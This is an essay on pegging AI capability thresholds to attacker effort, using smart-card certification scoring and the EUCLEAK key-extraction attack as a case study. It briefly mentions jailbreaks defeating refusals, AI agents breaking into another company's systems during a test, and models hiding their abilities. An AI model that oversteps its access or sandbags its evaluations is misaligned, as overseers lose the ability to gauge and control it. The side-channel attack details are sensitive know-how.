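# Attacker effort as a yardstick for AI capability thresholds

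## Why a capability threshold shifts when elicitation improves

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers specified safeguards or restrictions. For example, a developer might commit to adding stronger protections before releasing any model that can guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. AI companies began publishing safety policies of this kind in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

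*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three quantities on which developers could set limits. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is what ultimately matters, but estimates of it are still unreliable. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to estimate than risk, and the paper recommends that companies rely mainly on it for now. The paper also calls capability an imperfect proxy, because harm depends on conditions outside the model, including how many malicious people there are and what means they have.

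OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It also extended automated monitoring to all use of Astra with tools (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). (A two-week training pause in the same period had a second cause, an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.) On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.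 Two days later it released Astra with the added protections listed in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI could therefore still release a model that had crossed the threshold, but it had to meet a higher standard first.

### Testing a model against a threshold

To apply a threshold, testers have to turn its description of a dangerous ability into tasks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the usual methods. The simplest, which takes days, is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is too strong for that comparison, testers look for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as troubleshooting virology experiments. If the model has every skill known to be a bottleneck, testers may run a simulation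 in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without.

A model's score on a capability test depends on how the tester sets it up. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, extra computing at run time or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A model that can run code and check its own output will complete tasks it fails in a plain chat window. The tester has to decide how much elicitation to do before accepting a failure as evidence that the model can't do the task.

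METR (2024) recommended that testers first give the model good tools and basic fine-tuning, then sort the failures that remain. Some failures are spurious, as when a bug cuts off the task instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Testers should repair these or count the run as a success, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove the problem. Other failures are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and they stand if a good-faith attempt at improvement does not help. METR also recognised a middle group, where an easy correction for one task would cause trouble on others. It described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. Its treatment of refusals is still persuasive, because a model's refusal to write an exploit is not evidence that it cannot write one.

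A test result therefore describes a model together with a set of methods at a certain date. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same assessment with later ones. Methods often improve quickly just after a release, as many more people start to experiment. The Forum suggests that developers leave a margin for such improvement or treat results as valid only for a limited time.

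The same difficulty can appear within a single day of testing, when testers change how much computing a model uses at run time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Models get further through it as testers allow them more tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no plateau up to 100 million. A model that fails all ten attempts at that budget might complete the attack at a larger one. The paper concludes that a threshold has to fix the computing budget and the test setup, because otherwise a model can test below the threshold and still exceed it for anyone who uses more computing. Fixing both makes results comparable between companies, but the results still go out of date because attackers can use next year's tools.

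Threshold drift, as used here, is the change in what a fixed threshold or test implies as elicitation or attack tools improve. How much a developer can do about it depends on who holds the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a developer who keeps the model secure on its own servers can repeat its tests as methods advance and respond if the results worsen. A developer who has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can also repeat the tests, but cannot withdraw the model.

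### Three kinds of effort

Discussions of how hard it is to misuse a model tend to conflate three separate efforts, and no one can attach a number to a threshold without first distinguishing them.

An attacker who wants to cause harm with a model has to put in three kinds of effort. The first is drawing the ability out of the model, which may mean writing software that lets it work through a long intrusion or collecting examples for fine-tuning. The second is getting past the safeguards, which are measures that stop users from obtaining dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and account checks. The third is carrying out the harm with the model's help, which may involve renting servers, buying materials or finding a laboratory. Someone with an ordinary account has to do all three. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights still has to draw out the ability and carry out the harm, but can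 remove the refusals with little effort and doesn't face account checks.

Bypassing refusals is easily confused with eliciting more capability, because a clever prompt may both defeat a refusal and improve the answer. METR's survey of company policies, for instance, gives the later discovery of jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) as a reason why tests can underestimate capability. OpenAI measured capability and refusals separately when it tested Astra. It tested the model's skill at writing exploits under a special access programme for defenders, outside the default configuration. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate suggests better safeguards, but it does not change Astra's skill at writing exploits.

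The effort of getting past safeguards is a poor basis for a capability threshold. If a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards, but the developer tests the model with safeguards already in place, a new filter can make a dangerous model appear harmless and so remove the requirement for the filter. This effort is a better measure of whether safeguards are strong enough once the threshold has triggered them.

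The effort of carrying out the harm has more to recommend it because it is closest to what people fear. A threshold that refers to a novice building a weapon with a model's help already partly measures this effort. However, the effort can change with the price of laboratory equipment, even if the model and elicitation stay the same. It is also hard to test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that legal and safety limits confine testers to stand-ins for the dangerous task, and that a well-organised study removes some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory.

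The remaining option is to measure the effort needed to elicit the capability. A developer can do this on a copy of the model that rarely refuses, and the result depends only on the model and on current methods and prices. This effort is the most practical basis for a capability threshold, provided the capability is demanding enough that having it would bring an attacker much closer to causing harm. A threshold based on the effort needed to elicit textbook chemistry, for example, would be precise but useless because it wouldn't meet that condition.

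The approach is also limited because some thresholds, such as those for automated AI research, don't involve an attacker. Redwood Research distinguishes elicitation that simulates a human adversary from elicitation meant to bound what the model might do on its own when deployed. Attacker effort is a natural measure for the first kind, but it is of little use for assessing a model that is hiding its abilities or acting against its developer.

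### The least effort and when it crosses a threshold

Let e(C, M, t) stand for the least effort needed to obtain capability C from model M at date t, starting from a copy of the model without safeguards. In symbols:

e(C, M, t) = the minimum, over all methods known at date t that obtain C from M, of the cost of using the method at date t

Effort has several components, including time, expertise and equipment, which certification schemes combine in points, but a single sum of money is enough to show the logic. In this definition, the model M stays the same while the list of known methods grows, so a new method can lower the minimum but never raise it. Existing methods usually become cheaper as well, because later users can download code that the first person had to pay to develop. The value of e can rise for other reasons, for example if computing becomes more expensive, but improvements in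 elicitation can only lower it.

An effort-pegged threshold is a capability threshold that a model crosses when an attacker can get the dangerous result with no more than a stated effort E, that is, when e(C, M, t) ≤ E. Stating E also fills a gap that reviewers have found in existing policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon's framework for referring to "reliable elicitation" by malicious actors without specifying who they are or what resources they have.

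In a toy example with invented figures, the cheapest way to obtain C from a model costs $200,000 at release. Better elicitation then halves that cost every six months. The developer has set E at $25,000.

| Months after release | Least effort e | Threshold at $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | Not crossed |
| 6 | $100,000 | Not crossed |
| 12 | $50,000 | Not crossed |
| 18 | $25,000 | Crossed |

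The model crosses the threshold after 18 months, although nobody has changed it. Suppose the developer tested it at release with $25,000 worth of effort, failed to obtain C, and correctly recorded the threshold as not crossed. If the same team reruns the same scripts in month 18, it will probably get the same reassuring result, but a new team with the same budget and current methods will succeed.

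With a halving time h and a starting cost e₀, the time to crossing is h × log₂(e₀/E), which here is 6 × log₂ 8, or 18 months. If the cost halves every three months instead, the model crosses after nine. If the testers overlooked a method that would have cost $100,000 at release, the true date is month 12, because an error of a factor of two shortens the time by one halving time. The margin that Frontier Model Forum recommends can also be measured in halving times, since each doubling of e₀/E gives the developer one more before it has to act. Real progress is unlikely to be this smooth. One published technique could remove most of the cost in a week, so the formula is better for planning the next test than for replacing it.

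Testing cannot measure e directly. A tester who obtains C for $30,000 has shown that e is at most $30,000, but one who spends that much and fails has shown only that one team's methods fell short, and a better method may cost less. Redwood Research proposes using a test team with more labour and skill than the adversaries it represents, such as 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. The comparison is reasonable on a given date, but no company can hire a team that represents everything researchers will publish over the following two years.

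### What security certification scores

Security certification has faced a version of this problem for decades, with products such as bank cards, payment terminals and safes. The roles are similar across schemes. A developer submits a product, often with its design documents, and an independent test laboratory examines and attacks it. A certifying body, in some schemes a government agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews the laboratory's report. If the findings are good enough, the certifying body issues a certificate for a particular version of the product and a stated level of resistance.

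Evaluators score the easiest successful attack they can find by how much effort it demands of the attacker. They cannot certify that a product is invulnerable, because they can try only the attacks they know or can devise in the time available. With unlimited time and equipment, someone will eventually cut open any safe and probe the circuits of any chip. But a laboratory can estimate effort, and buyers can use that estimate. A bank, for example, wants to know whether breaking a card costs a criminal more than the card is worth.

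A certified product passes when attacking it takes more effort than a set limit, whereas an AI model triggers safeguards when getting a dangerous result from it takes less. Chip makers therefore work to raise the effort an attack requires, while AI developers routinely lower e, the effort needed to draw out a dangerous ability, from one model to the next. This happens because customers pay for skill with tools and long tasks, and that skill also makes dangerous abilities easier to draw out. Only the effort of getting past a model's safeguards is like a certified product's score, in that higher is better and the developer can raise it by design.

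A laboratory that lacks skill will overestimate the effort an attack takes, so a weak product will get its certificate. In the same way, an AI tester who lacks skill will overestimate e, and a dangerous model will go without the safeguards it should have triggered. Old results also overestimate the effort, because tools improve after the test and make attacks easier.

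## Smart cards: scoring attacks by time, expertise and equipment

Smart cards are the small chips in documents such as bank cards and passports. They store secret keys, and an attacker who buys or steals one can work on it in private for months. Evaluators test them under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer product security that first appeared in 1996. According to Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, smart cards accounted for about half of all certificates since 1999, and 98% of those at the most demanding level of vulnerability testing.

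Attack potential is the standard's point score for the effort an attack needs. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026) describes the general method, in which an evaluator adds up scores for five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and window of opportunity (how easily and for how long an attacker can reach the product).

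Smart-card evaluators use a more detailed version, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (v3.2.1, February 2024), which European certification bodies maintain with chip makers and test laboratories. It replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards an attack uses up, adds a factor for special test samples, and splits every attack into two phases.

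### Identification and exploitation

Identification is the work of creating an attack, including any equipment the attacker has to build, and showing that it succeeds on the product. It ends with a script that describes the attack step by step. Exploitation is the work of repeating the attack on another card using that script, and evaluators assume that a different person does it. For example, the first attacker may spend weeks finding the right spot and moment to fire a laser at the chip, while the second can read both from the script.

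The general method has no such split. The smart-card community added it because certificate users need to know how much effort an attack takes once somebody has published a script for it online. In practice, rival criminal groups may keep their scripts to themselves, so full sharing is a worst case. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation points without fully carrying out that phase.

| Factor and level | Identification | Exploitation |
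|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Time: under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Time: under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Time: under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Time: over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Time: over four months (extrapolated only) | 6 | 10 |
| Time: not practical | High | High |
| Expertise: layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise: proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise: expert | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise: multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge: public | 0 | 0 |
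| Knowledge: restricted | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge: sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| Knowledge: critical | 6 | 5 |
| Knowledge: critical+ | 9 | High |
| Knowledge: not practical | High | High |
| Cards needed: under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cards needed: under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Cards needed: under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| Cards needed: over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Cards needed: not practical | High | High |
| Equipment: none | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment: standard | 1 | 2 |
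| Equipment: specialised | 3 | 4 |
| Equipment: bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| Equipment: multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples: public or not needed | 0 | Not allowed |
| Special test samples: restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| Special test samples: sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| Special test samples: critical | 9 | Not allowed |
| Special test samples: not practical (known secrets only) | High | Not allowed |

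"High" in the table means that the attack is of no practical use and the product gets the top rating against it, whatever the other factors. A chip package that is hard to remove can add up to two points in identification and four in exploitation. Needing several similar sets of specialised equipment adds one point.

Scoring an attack requires judgement mostly in choosing the level. An expert can devise attacks, adapt complex ones to a new target or operate machines that require long training. A proficient attacker can follow a detailed procedure and adjust the settings that a manual describes. "Multiple expert" requires expertise in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. Knowledge of the target ranges from public documents to "critical+" design information, which only a few individuals at the developer can see.

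Whether an attack is practical depends on how the card is used. If a card holds only its own keys and the issuer blocks it within days of a reported loss, extracting those keys in a week is useless. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile. As a general time limit for a practical attack, evaluators can use three to five years, roughly the life of one generation of cards. The number of cards needed also matters. With n cards in production, identification stops being practical when it takes n/(1 + (log n)²) cards or 2,000, whichever is lower. For a production run of 20,000, the limit is 1,025.

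The sum of both phases gives the rating, which is the level of attack potential that the product can resist.

| Rating | Points for both phases together |
|---|---|
| High | 31 or more |
| Moderate | 25 to 30 |
| Enhanced-basic | 21 to 24 |
| Basic | 16 to 20 |
| No rating | 15 or fewer |

A chip is rated by the easiest attack against it, so one aiming for the top level fails if evaluators find a single workable attack that totals 30 points.

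### One attack at three dates

Suppose an expert with sensitive design information extracts a key by disturbing a chip with a laser while it encrypts data. The expert spends two months building a custom laser bench and finding the right settings. Another expert with the same kind of bench then needs several days for each further card. The first column of figures below gives the score for this attack, and the other two give its scores after the equipment and the technique have improved.

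| Factor | Custom bench | Bench on general sale | Routine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: expertise | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: knowledge | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Identification: cards needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification: equipment | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploitation: time | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Exploitation: equipment | 6 | 4 | 4 |
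| Total | 33 | 29 | 20 |
| Rating | High | Moderate | Basic |

With the custom bench, identification scores 19 points and exploitation 14, for a total of 33, so the chip is rated high. Then a manufacturer starts selling a comparable bench for €150,000. The equipment now counts only as specialised, and the total falls to 29. Some years later, the bench comes with good software and a thorough manual, so a proficient attacker can work out the attack in under a week and repeat it in under a day. The total is now 20 and the rating is basic, although the chip has not changed.

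Some attacks lose fewer points as they become routine. A focused ion beam machine cuts and rewires circuits inside a chip. Running an advanced one takes so much training that the operator counts as an expert even when the attack is well known. With expert points in both phases, the routine attack would total 25 points, which is still moderate.

A shared key has the opposite effect. If every card contained the same master key, the first attacker to extract it could pass it on. Exploitation would add no points, and the 19 points for identification would give the chip a basic rating as soon as the first attack succeeded.

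### How the scheme keeps up with attackers

The fall from 33 to 20 is threshold drift, and smart-card evaluators have several rules for dealing with it. These rules keep the 31-point limit fixed and change how many points an attack earns.

A mature attack is one so well established that evaluators no longer award points for the effort of inventing it. Suppose an expert took two months to develop a new technique, and applying it to the next chip takes three days. Until the technique is mature, evaluators include the development time when they score the attack on the next chip, so they give five points for identification time. Once it is mature, they count only the three days and give two points. For an attack otherwise like the one with the custom bench, this change alone lowers the total from 33 to 30 and the rating from high to moderate.

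A certification body decides, without a formula, the date when an attack becomes mature. The JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), where certification bodies, laboratories and developers discuss attacks, then harmonises that date between countries. The Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) left the date to the certification body alone. Without harmonisation, a developer could seek certification in a country where a known attack still counted as new.

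Evaluators classify equipment mainly by purchase price and availability. A tool that costs up to €10,000 is standard, one between €10,000 and €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. The price can be for a new or refurbished machine, so a cheaper second-hand market can move a tool down a category. Evaluators may also reconsider a bespoke label if attackers can rent the machine, whereas renting did not affect the score in the 2013 edition.

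The bands come with a list of typical tools, which experts revise as the market changes. In 2013 all scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beam machines were classed as bespoke. By 2024 the low-end versions of both were classed as specialised, so an attack that needs one of these in both phases scored four points less. Personal computers linked across the internet were an example of bespoke equipment in 2013, but hundreds of linked computers are now an example of specialised equipment. A high-end graphics card is classed as standard equipment.

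The two editions give the same points for each level of expertise and each category of equipment. Experts dealt with eleven years of progress by moving tools between categories, which is easier to agree on than new weights for the whole table. They also raised some scores by giving closely guarded test samples nine points instead of six and adding a step for attacks that take more than four months.

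The European Union has its own edition for EUCC, its Common Criteria certification scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 of that edition applicable in December 2025. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, is the text that the member states' certification group endorsed earlier that year. It is based on the international version 3.2.1. Its change history lists a clarification of who may access critical+ information and a reference to new guidance on composite products, such as an application on a certified chip, but no change to the points. One difference from the international text is that certification bodies harmonise the date of maturity within the EU scheme, with no mention of JHAS at that point.

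The new EU edition applies to certifications and reassessments that begin after it takes effect, while certifications already under way can keep using the older one. This means the table doesn't have to change for a developer halfway through an evaluation, but some certificates are based on a slightly outdated table.

### Scoring more time than the laboratory spent

Testing a new chip takes a laboratory about three person-months, and evaluators rarely attack one product for longer than three months. Real attackers have no such time limit, so evaluators estimate how long the easiest attack would take to complete and score that estimate instead of the hours they worked.

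For example, suppose evaluators can record a million measurements of a chip's power consumption per day. They study how quickly the key leaks with some protections switched off, and calculate that the attack on the real product would need 150 million measurements, or about five months. They can then score the attack as taking more than four months, which earns 16 points across both phases instead of the 13 for more than one month. The three extra points raise a total of 28 to the 31 that the top rating requires.

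The extra step is an exception, and evaluators must justify it with measurements or analysis that show how the attack scales. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. If a developer disputes a well-argued extrapolation, the laboratory runs tests beyond those already planned.

This is a reasonable way to score an attack that nobody has time to finish, but it relies on the method staying the same. If a better analysis needed only a tenth as many measurements, the five months would shrink to 15 days and the attack's score would fall by seven points.

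### Machine-learning attacks and special samples

Side-channel attacks recover a chip's secret key from physical measurements taken while it runs, such as its power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. In the machine-learning version, the attacker trains a model on measurements from a chip whose key is known, then uses it to recover the target chip's key. These attacks can defeat chips that withstand older statistical methods.

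Laboratories have an advantage here because developers can supply them with special samples. An "open sample" lets the evaluator run test software or bypass certain protections. On a "sample with known secrets", the evaluator knows or sets the key, as training requires. Criminals would have to steal such a sample or persuade an insider to hand one over.

Evaluators deal with this by scoring the attack twice, once for an attacker who has no special samples and once for the attack as they performed it. To the second score they add as many as nine points for the difficulty of obtaining the samples. Normally the lower total counts. But if the attack is impractical without the samples, the samples are not public, and the developer formally declares that cards in the field lack the relevant feature, evaluators discard the score with samples and rate the product's resistance to that attack as high.

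A machine-learning attack can qualify for this exception because it does not work without training. But an attacker may be able to train on a "sibling product", the guidance's term for a product on the market that shares the relevant features but has fewer protections or more functions. If anyone can buy the sibling, but its usefulness as a substitute is not public knowledge, the sample is worth two points instead of nine, and the chip may also lose the exception.

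Without a rule like this, laboratories would fail chips that no outsider could break. But the rule also makes the rating depend on how well the developer guards its samples and whether a suitable sibling exists, which have little to do with how well the chip hides its key.

### Is it right to add the points?

The levels of each factor are ranked, but ranking alone does not justify adding their scores. When evaluators add three points for specialised equipment to three points for a few weeks of work, they treat the two as equal obstacles, though they are not equal for every attacker. A university laboratory may already own a suitable microscope but lack the time for the attack, and a criminal group with weeks to spare may not have the equipment.

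A partial defence is that the points behave somewhat like logarithms. In identification, going from an hour to a day, from a day to a week and from a week to a month adds one point each time, although each step multiplies the hours. Suppose that N₀ people would like to break a chip, and that each point of difficulty leaves a fraction r of them able to do it. Then the number of capable attackers at a score of s is:

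N = N₀ × rˢ

Adding points is then the same as multiplying fractions. If r were 0.7, the fall from 33 to 29 in the laser example would roughly quadruple the number of capable attackers. Nobody has measured r for smart cards in this way, but the model shows what would have to be true for adding the points to make sense.

It would also require the factors to be independent, and they are not. People who can use a bespoke machine are usually experts, so evaluators should expect some consistency between the expertise and equipment ratings. Adding both partly counts one obstacle twice. The guidance prevents some double counting. For instance, evaluators count complex software written by an attacker either as bespoke equipment or as time and expertise, and they may not count it again in exploitation.

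The weights are also a matter of judgement, and other schemes use different ones. The car industry's standard, ISO/SAE 21434, contains an example table derived from the same general method. It gives 17 points for time to an attack that takes up to six months and four to one that takes up to a month (Breier and Hou, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026). The same reduction in time lowers the score for the identification phase of a smart-card attack by only two or three points. The weights in *CRESS* (2026), a scoring system for attacks that use hardware reverse engineering, come from interviews with experts, who gave the availability of information about a device less weight than the complexity of the attack. In smart-card identification, by contrast, knowledge can earn up to nine points and expertise only seven. The interviews make the source of the weights clear, although a different group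 of experts might produce different ones.

Adding the two phases together is harder to defend than adding the factors. Evaluators separate the phases because users need to know how much effort it takes to repeat an attack, and the total hides this. Suppose two attacks both total 31 points. The first scores 17 for identification and 14 for exploitation, because every repetition takes an expert several days on a bespoke machine. The second scores 26 and 5, because a team of experts needs months to invent it, but afterwards a layman can repeat it in an afternoon with standard equipment. The second attack is far more dangerous once its script is public, yet the chip gets the same rating in both cases.

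Breier and Hou report that Schröder and Breier used separate indicators to measure damage and attacker effort for machine-learning models in automated driving, and concluded that a single value cannot express the effort. This conclusion supports publishing the factors next to any total, but it doesn't rule out using a total for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to issue a certificate.

### Do laboratories give the same scores?

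Small differences in judgement can decide whether a smart card gets a certificate. Slegers set out plausible levels for an expert's attack with a very long identification phase, specialised or bespoke equipment, and varying needs for knowledge and cards. The totals started at 24, below the threshold of 31, and had no upper limit because a laboratory might judge that the attack takes too long to be practical.

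There is evidence that evaluators differ, but it comes from the general and automotive tables. To get a consistent set of scored vulnerabilities for an experiment, Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, who work for Italy's national cybersecurity agency, used 20 that the same evaluator had found, because different evaluators might interpret the factors differently. In the car industry, Greiner and colleagues discuss the difficulty of rating attacks realistically and consistently in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (2022). Breier and Hou report that Greiner's team found that analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently.

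So far, automation has not removed the need for judgement. Malacario and colleagues tried to predict attack potential from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used measure of how severe a software flaw is. Their better formula gave 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities the right level, with the errors split evenly between too high and too low. With so few cases, this is only a first attempt, and the team called for a larger dataset and a user guide to make evaluators' judgements more consistent.

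Smart-card evaluators can say they already have something like that guide. They count the cards an attack uses instead of judging a window of opportunity, and they have price bands and a list of tools. In *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations*, Boswell (2012), the technical manager of an evaluation laboratory, credited the expert groups with much of the consistency. Their members compare attacks in technical detail, agree on example ratings and set expectations for what laboratories must test. Boswell noted that the Common Criteria's management committee wanted other product types to adopt the same model.

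If a laboratory and a developer still disagree, they discuss it with the certification body, which makes the final decision. Each certificate therefore has one official score, but another laboratory might not have reached the same score independently. Boswell gave no figures on agreement between laboratories and listed repeatability first among the remaining challenges. Certification bodies could test repeatability directly by giving several laboratories the same chip and comparing their totals before any discussion.

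### When an attack becomes public

Publishing an attack can immediately change its score. The first person to attack a component may need months to learn how it behaves, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the equipment. Breier and Hou calculated that this changes the points for time and expertise in the automotive table by up to 16. That is more than the width of any of the table's three lowest difficulty bands, which span 14, six and five points. They also scored four hardware attacks under different assumptions about publication and who the attacker is, and three of them changed rating. One of these, a fault attack using electromagnetic pulses, received all four possible ratings.

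The smart-card table is less sensitive to publication because it scores identification and exploitation separately. Evaluators score exploitation as if the attacker already had the script, so publishing the script does not lower those points. In the laser example, publication could remove at most the ten identification points for time and expertise. That would leave 23 points, or enhanced-basic, which is still two ratings lower. The exploitation subtotal is more stable than the identification subtotal, but it also falls when equipment becomes cheaper or easier to use.

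Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, argued that laboratories cannot keep up with public knowledge because their resources are limited, while attackers as a whole have no fixed budget and include experts. At the two lowest levels of vulnerability testing, the general method did not expect evaluators to know particular conference papers or university theses, which any attacker can read. Ruiz Gualda thought laboratories could compete best on products in restricted settings, where outsiders have little access. Outsiders can easily get smart cards, because millions of people carry them.

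When evaluators have developed an attack technique that isn't public, they must still score the attack by the effort an outsider would need, including the effort of developing the technique. This is fair as long as outsiders really lack the technique. But criminals and intelligence agencies do not announce what they have, and academic researchers sometimes find a weakness that evaluators missed, as with EUCLEAK, a 2024 attack on certified chips.

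Boswell described how a new attack enters the scheme. Researchers first characterise it and demonstrate it under ideal conditions, then refine it for practical use, while others look for countermeasures. At first, the certification community can do little except follow the research. The attack is ready to become a standard example that evaluations must cover only after laboratories and developers have adopted it, for example by building test benches. Power analysis, light attacks and attacks with two lasers all changed what evaluators had to test. This approach inevitably delays the inclusion of new attacks, but it spares developers from redesigning chips in response to every attack that works only under ideal conditions.

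The method takes continual work. Experts have to review the ratings regularly, and each new attack adds to the work a laboratory must finish in a few months. Boswell also saw a tension within the expert groups, since members have to share ideas with competitors who might take them. These difficulties are easier to manage for smart cards, where a large industry sells similar products, than they would be in a field with few laboratories and very different products.

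Updating the scoring table does not strengthen chips already in use. Eurosmart (2022), which represents the digital security industry, pointed out that a passport or identity card typically lasts ten years, during which fraudsters gain expertise and better tools. It recommended managing the resulting loss of security as a risk over the document's lifetime.

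## Certified chips that were later broken

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, September 2024) describes a way to extract secret keys from chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of secure chips. Roche, who works for the French security company NinjaLab, demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small USB device people use to log in to websites. The flaw had been in Infineon's code for about 14 years. During that time, the chips and the code passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing, and none led to a fix.

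### What the attack takes

The flaw affects ECDSA, a common method for making digital signatures. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number k and combines it with its permanent secret key d. If h is the digest of the signed message and (r, s) is the signature, then

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

where N is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore calculate the key. To make the signature, the chip has to compute the inverse of k, and the time Infineon's code took for this step depended on the number it was inverting. A probe held above the chip picks up the differences in its electromagnetic signal. Infineon had tried to disguise k by first multiplying it by another random number, but this mask was only 32 bits long, while k has up to 256 bits. An attacker can search through all the possible masks.

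The attacker needs physical access to the device, but only for a few minutes of measurement plus the time to open the case. Roche cut open one new YubiKey in a few minutes and dug a hole in another in seconds. An attacker who wanted to return the device unnoticed would have to repackage it, which Roche did not study. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche expected better engineering to bring this below one hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but was confident that the basic equipment would have been enough. The attacker has to measure again for each website, because the device creates a separate key for each, and may also need the victim's password.

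Developing the attack took much longer. Roche worked on it over two years, with long breaks, and at one point gave up. A YubiKey does not let anyone choose or read its keys, so Roche first studied a programmable smart card with a similar chip (a "sibling product" in the smart-card guidance), which was cheap and easy to buy. The attack worked on that card on 21 March 2024 and on the YubiKey 15 days later. Kondziela (2025) reported in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks in late 2024, with equipment built in its own laboratory.

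### How many points the attack would earn

Roche's account is detailed enough for a rough score under the 2024 smart-card table, offered here as an illustration, not an official rating. Where the account leaves a factor's level in doubt, the lower estimate uses the easier level and the higher estimate uses the harder one.

| Factor | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 5 | 6 |
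| Identification: expertise | 5 | 7 |
| Identification: knowledge | 0 | 0 |
| Identification: cards needed | 0 | 0 |
| Identification: equipment | 1 | 3 |
| Identification: special samples | 0 | 2 |
| Exploitation: time | 3 | 4 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 2 | 4 |
| Exploitation: equipment | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 30 |
| Rating | Basic | Moderate |

The two estimates differ mainly on whether the attack requires experts in more than one field, whether it needs the expensive oscilloscope, and whether the sibling card counts as a special sample. Both totals are below the 31 points the top level requires, so a laboratory that had known of this attack should have failed the chip at that level, although the higher total is close to 31.

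### Why the evaluations missed it

There are three possible explanations. Laboratories may have considered the attack and overestimated its difficulty (a wrong score). They may never have tried it (a missed attack). Or the attack may have been too difficult when they tested the chips and become easier as tools improved (an outdated score). The certificate was wrong from the day it was issued in the first two cases, and became obsolete only in the third.

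The evidence for obsolescence is weak. The attack relies on differences in timing, so it doesn't need very precise measurements, and Roche never had to open the chip's own packaging. The cheaper oscilloscope had a bandwidth of 500 MHz, which was ordinary in laboratories by 2010. Computers were slower then, but if the calculation can run in under an hour today, a machine twenty times slower would still finish it within a day. Even equipment costing more than €200,000 would have raised the lower estimate only to 26, but one more point would have been enough on the higher estimate, so obsolescence remains possible there.

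The evaluators more likely missed the attack. Roche first examined the signature step that multiplies an elliptic-curve point by k, found nothing, and only then turned to the inversion. Researchers had published attacks on a related way of computing inverses, but Roche knew of none on the version Infineon used. He quotes a 2020 paper that described this version as "considered safe" because nobody had published an attack on it. Evaluators who concentrated on known attacks could easily have overlooked the inversion.

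Roche spent the longest part of the project working out from measurements what Infineon's code did, whereas laboratories, according to Roche, can read the source code during an evaluation. Someone reading it for operations whose duration depends on a secret could have found the inversion without that work. A shortage of time or equipment is therefore a less convincing excuse for missing it.

A laboratory may still have noticed the variation and decided that the mask made it harmless. If so, its score was wrong, because it rated a practical attack as impractical. Public certification reports do not show whether this happened, since laboratories keep the details of their testing confidential.

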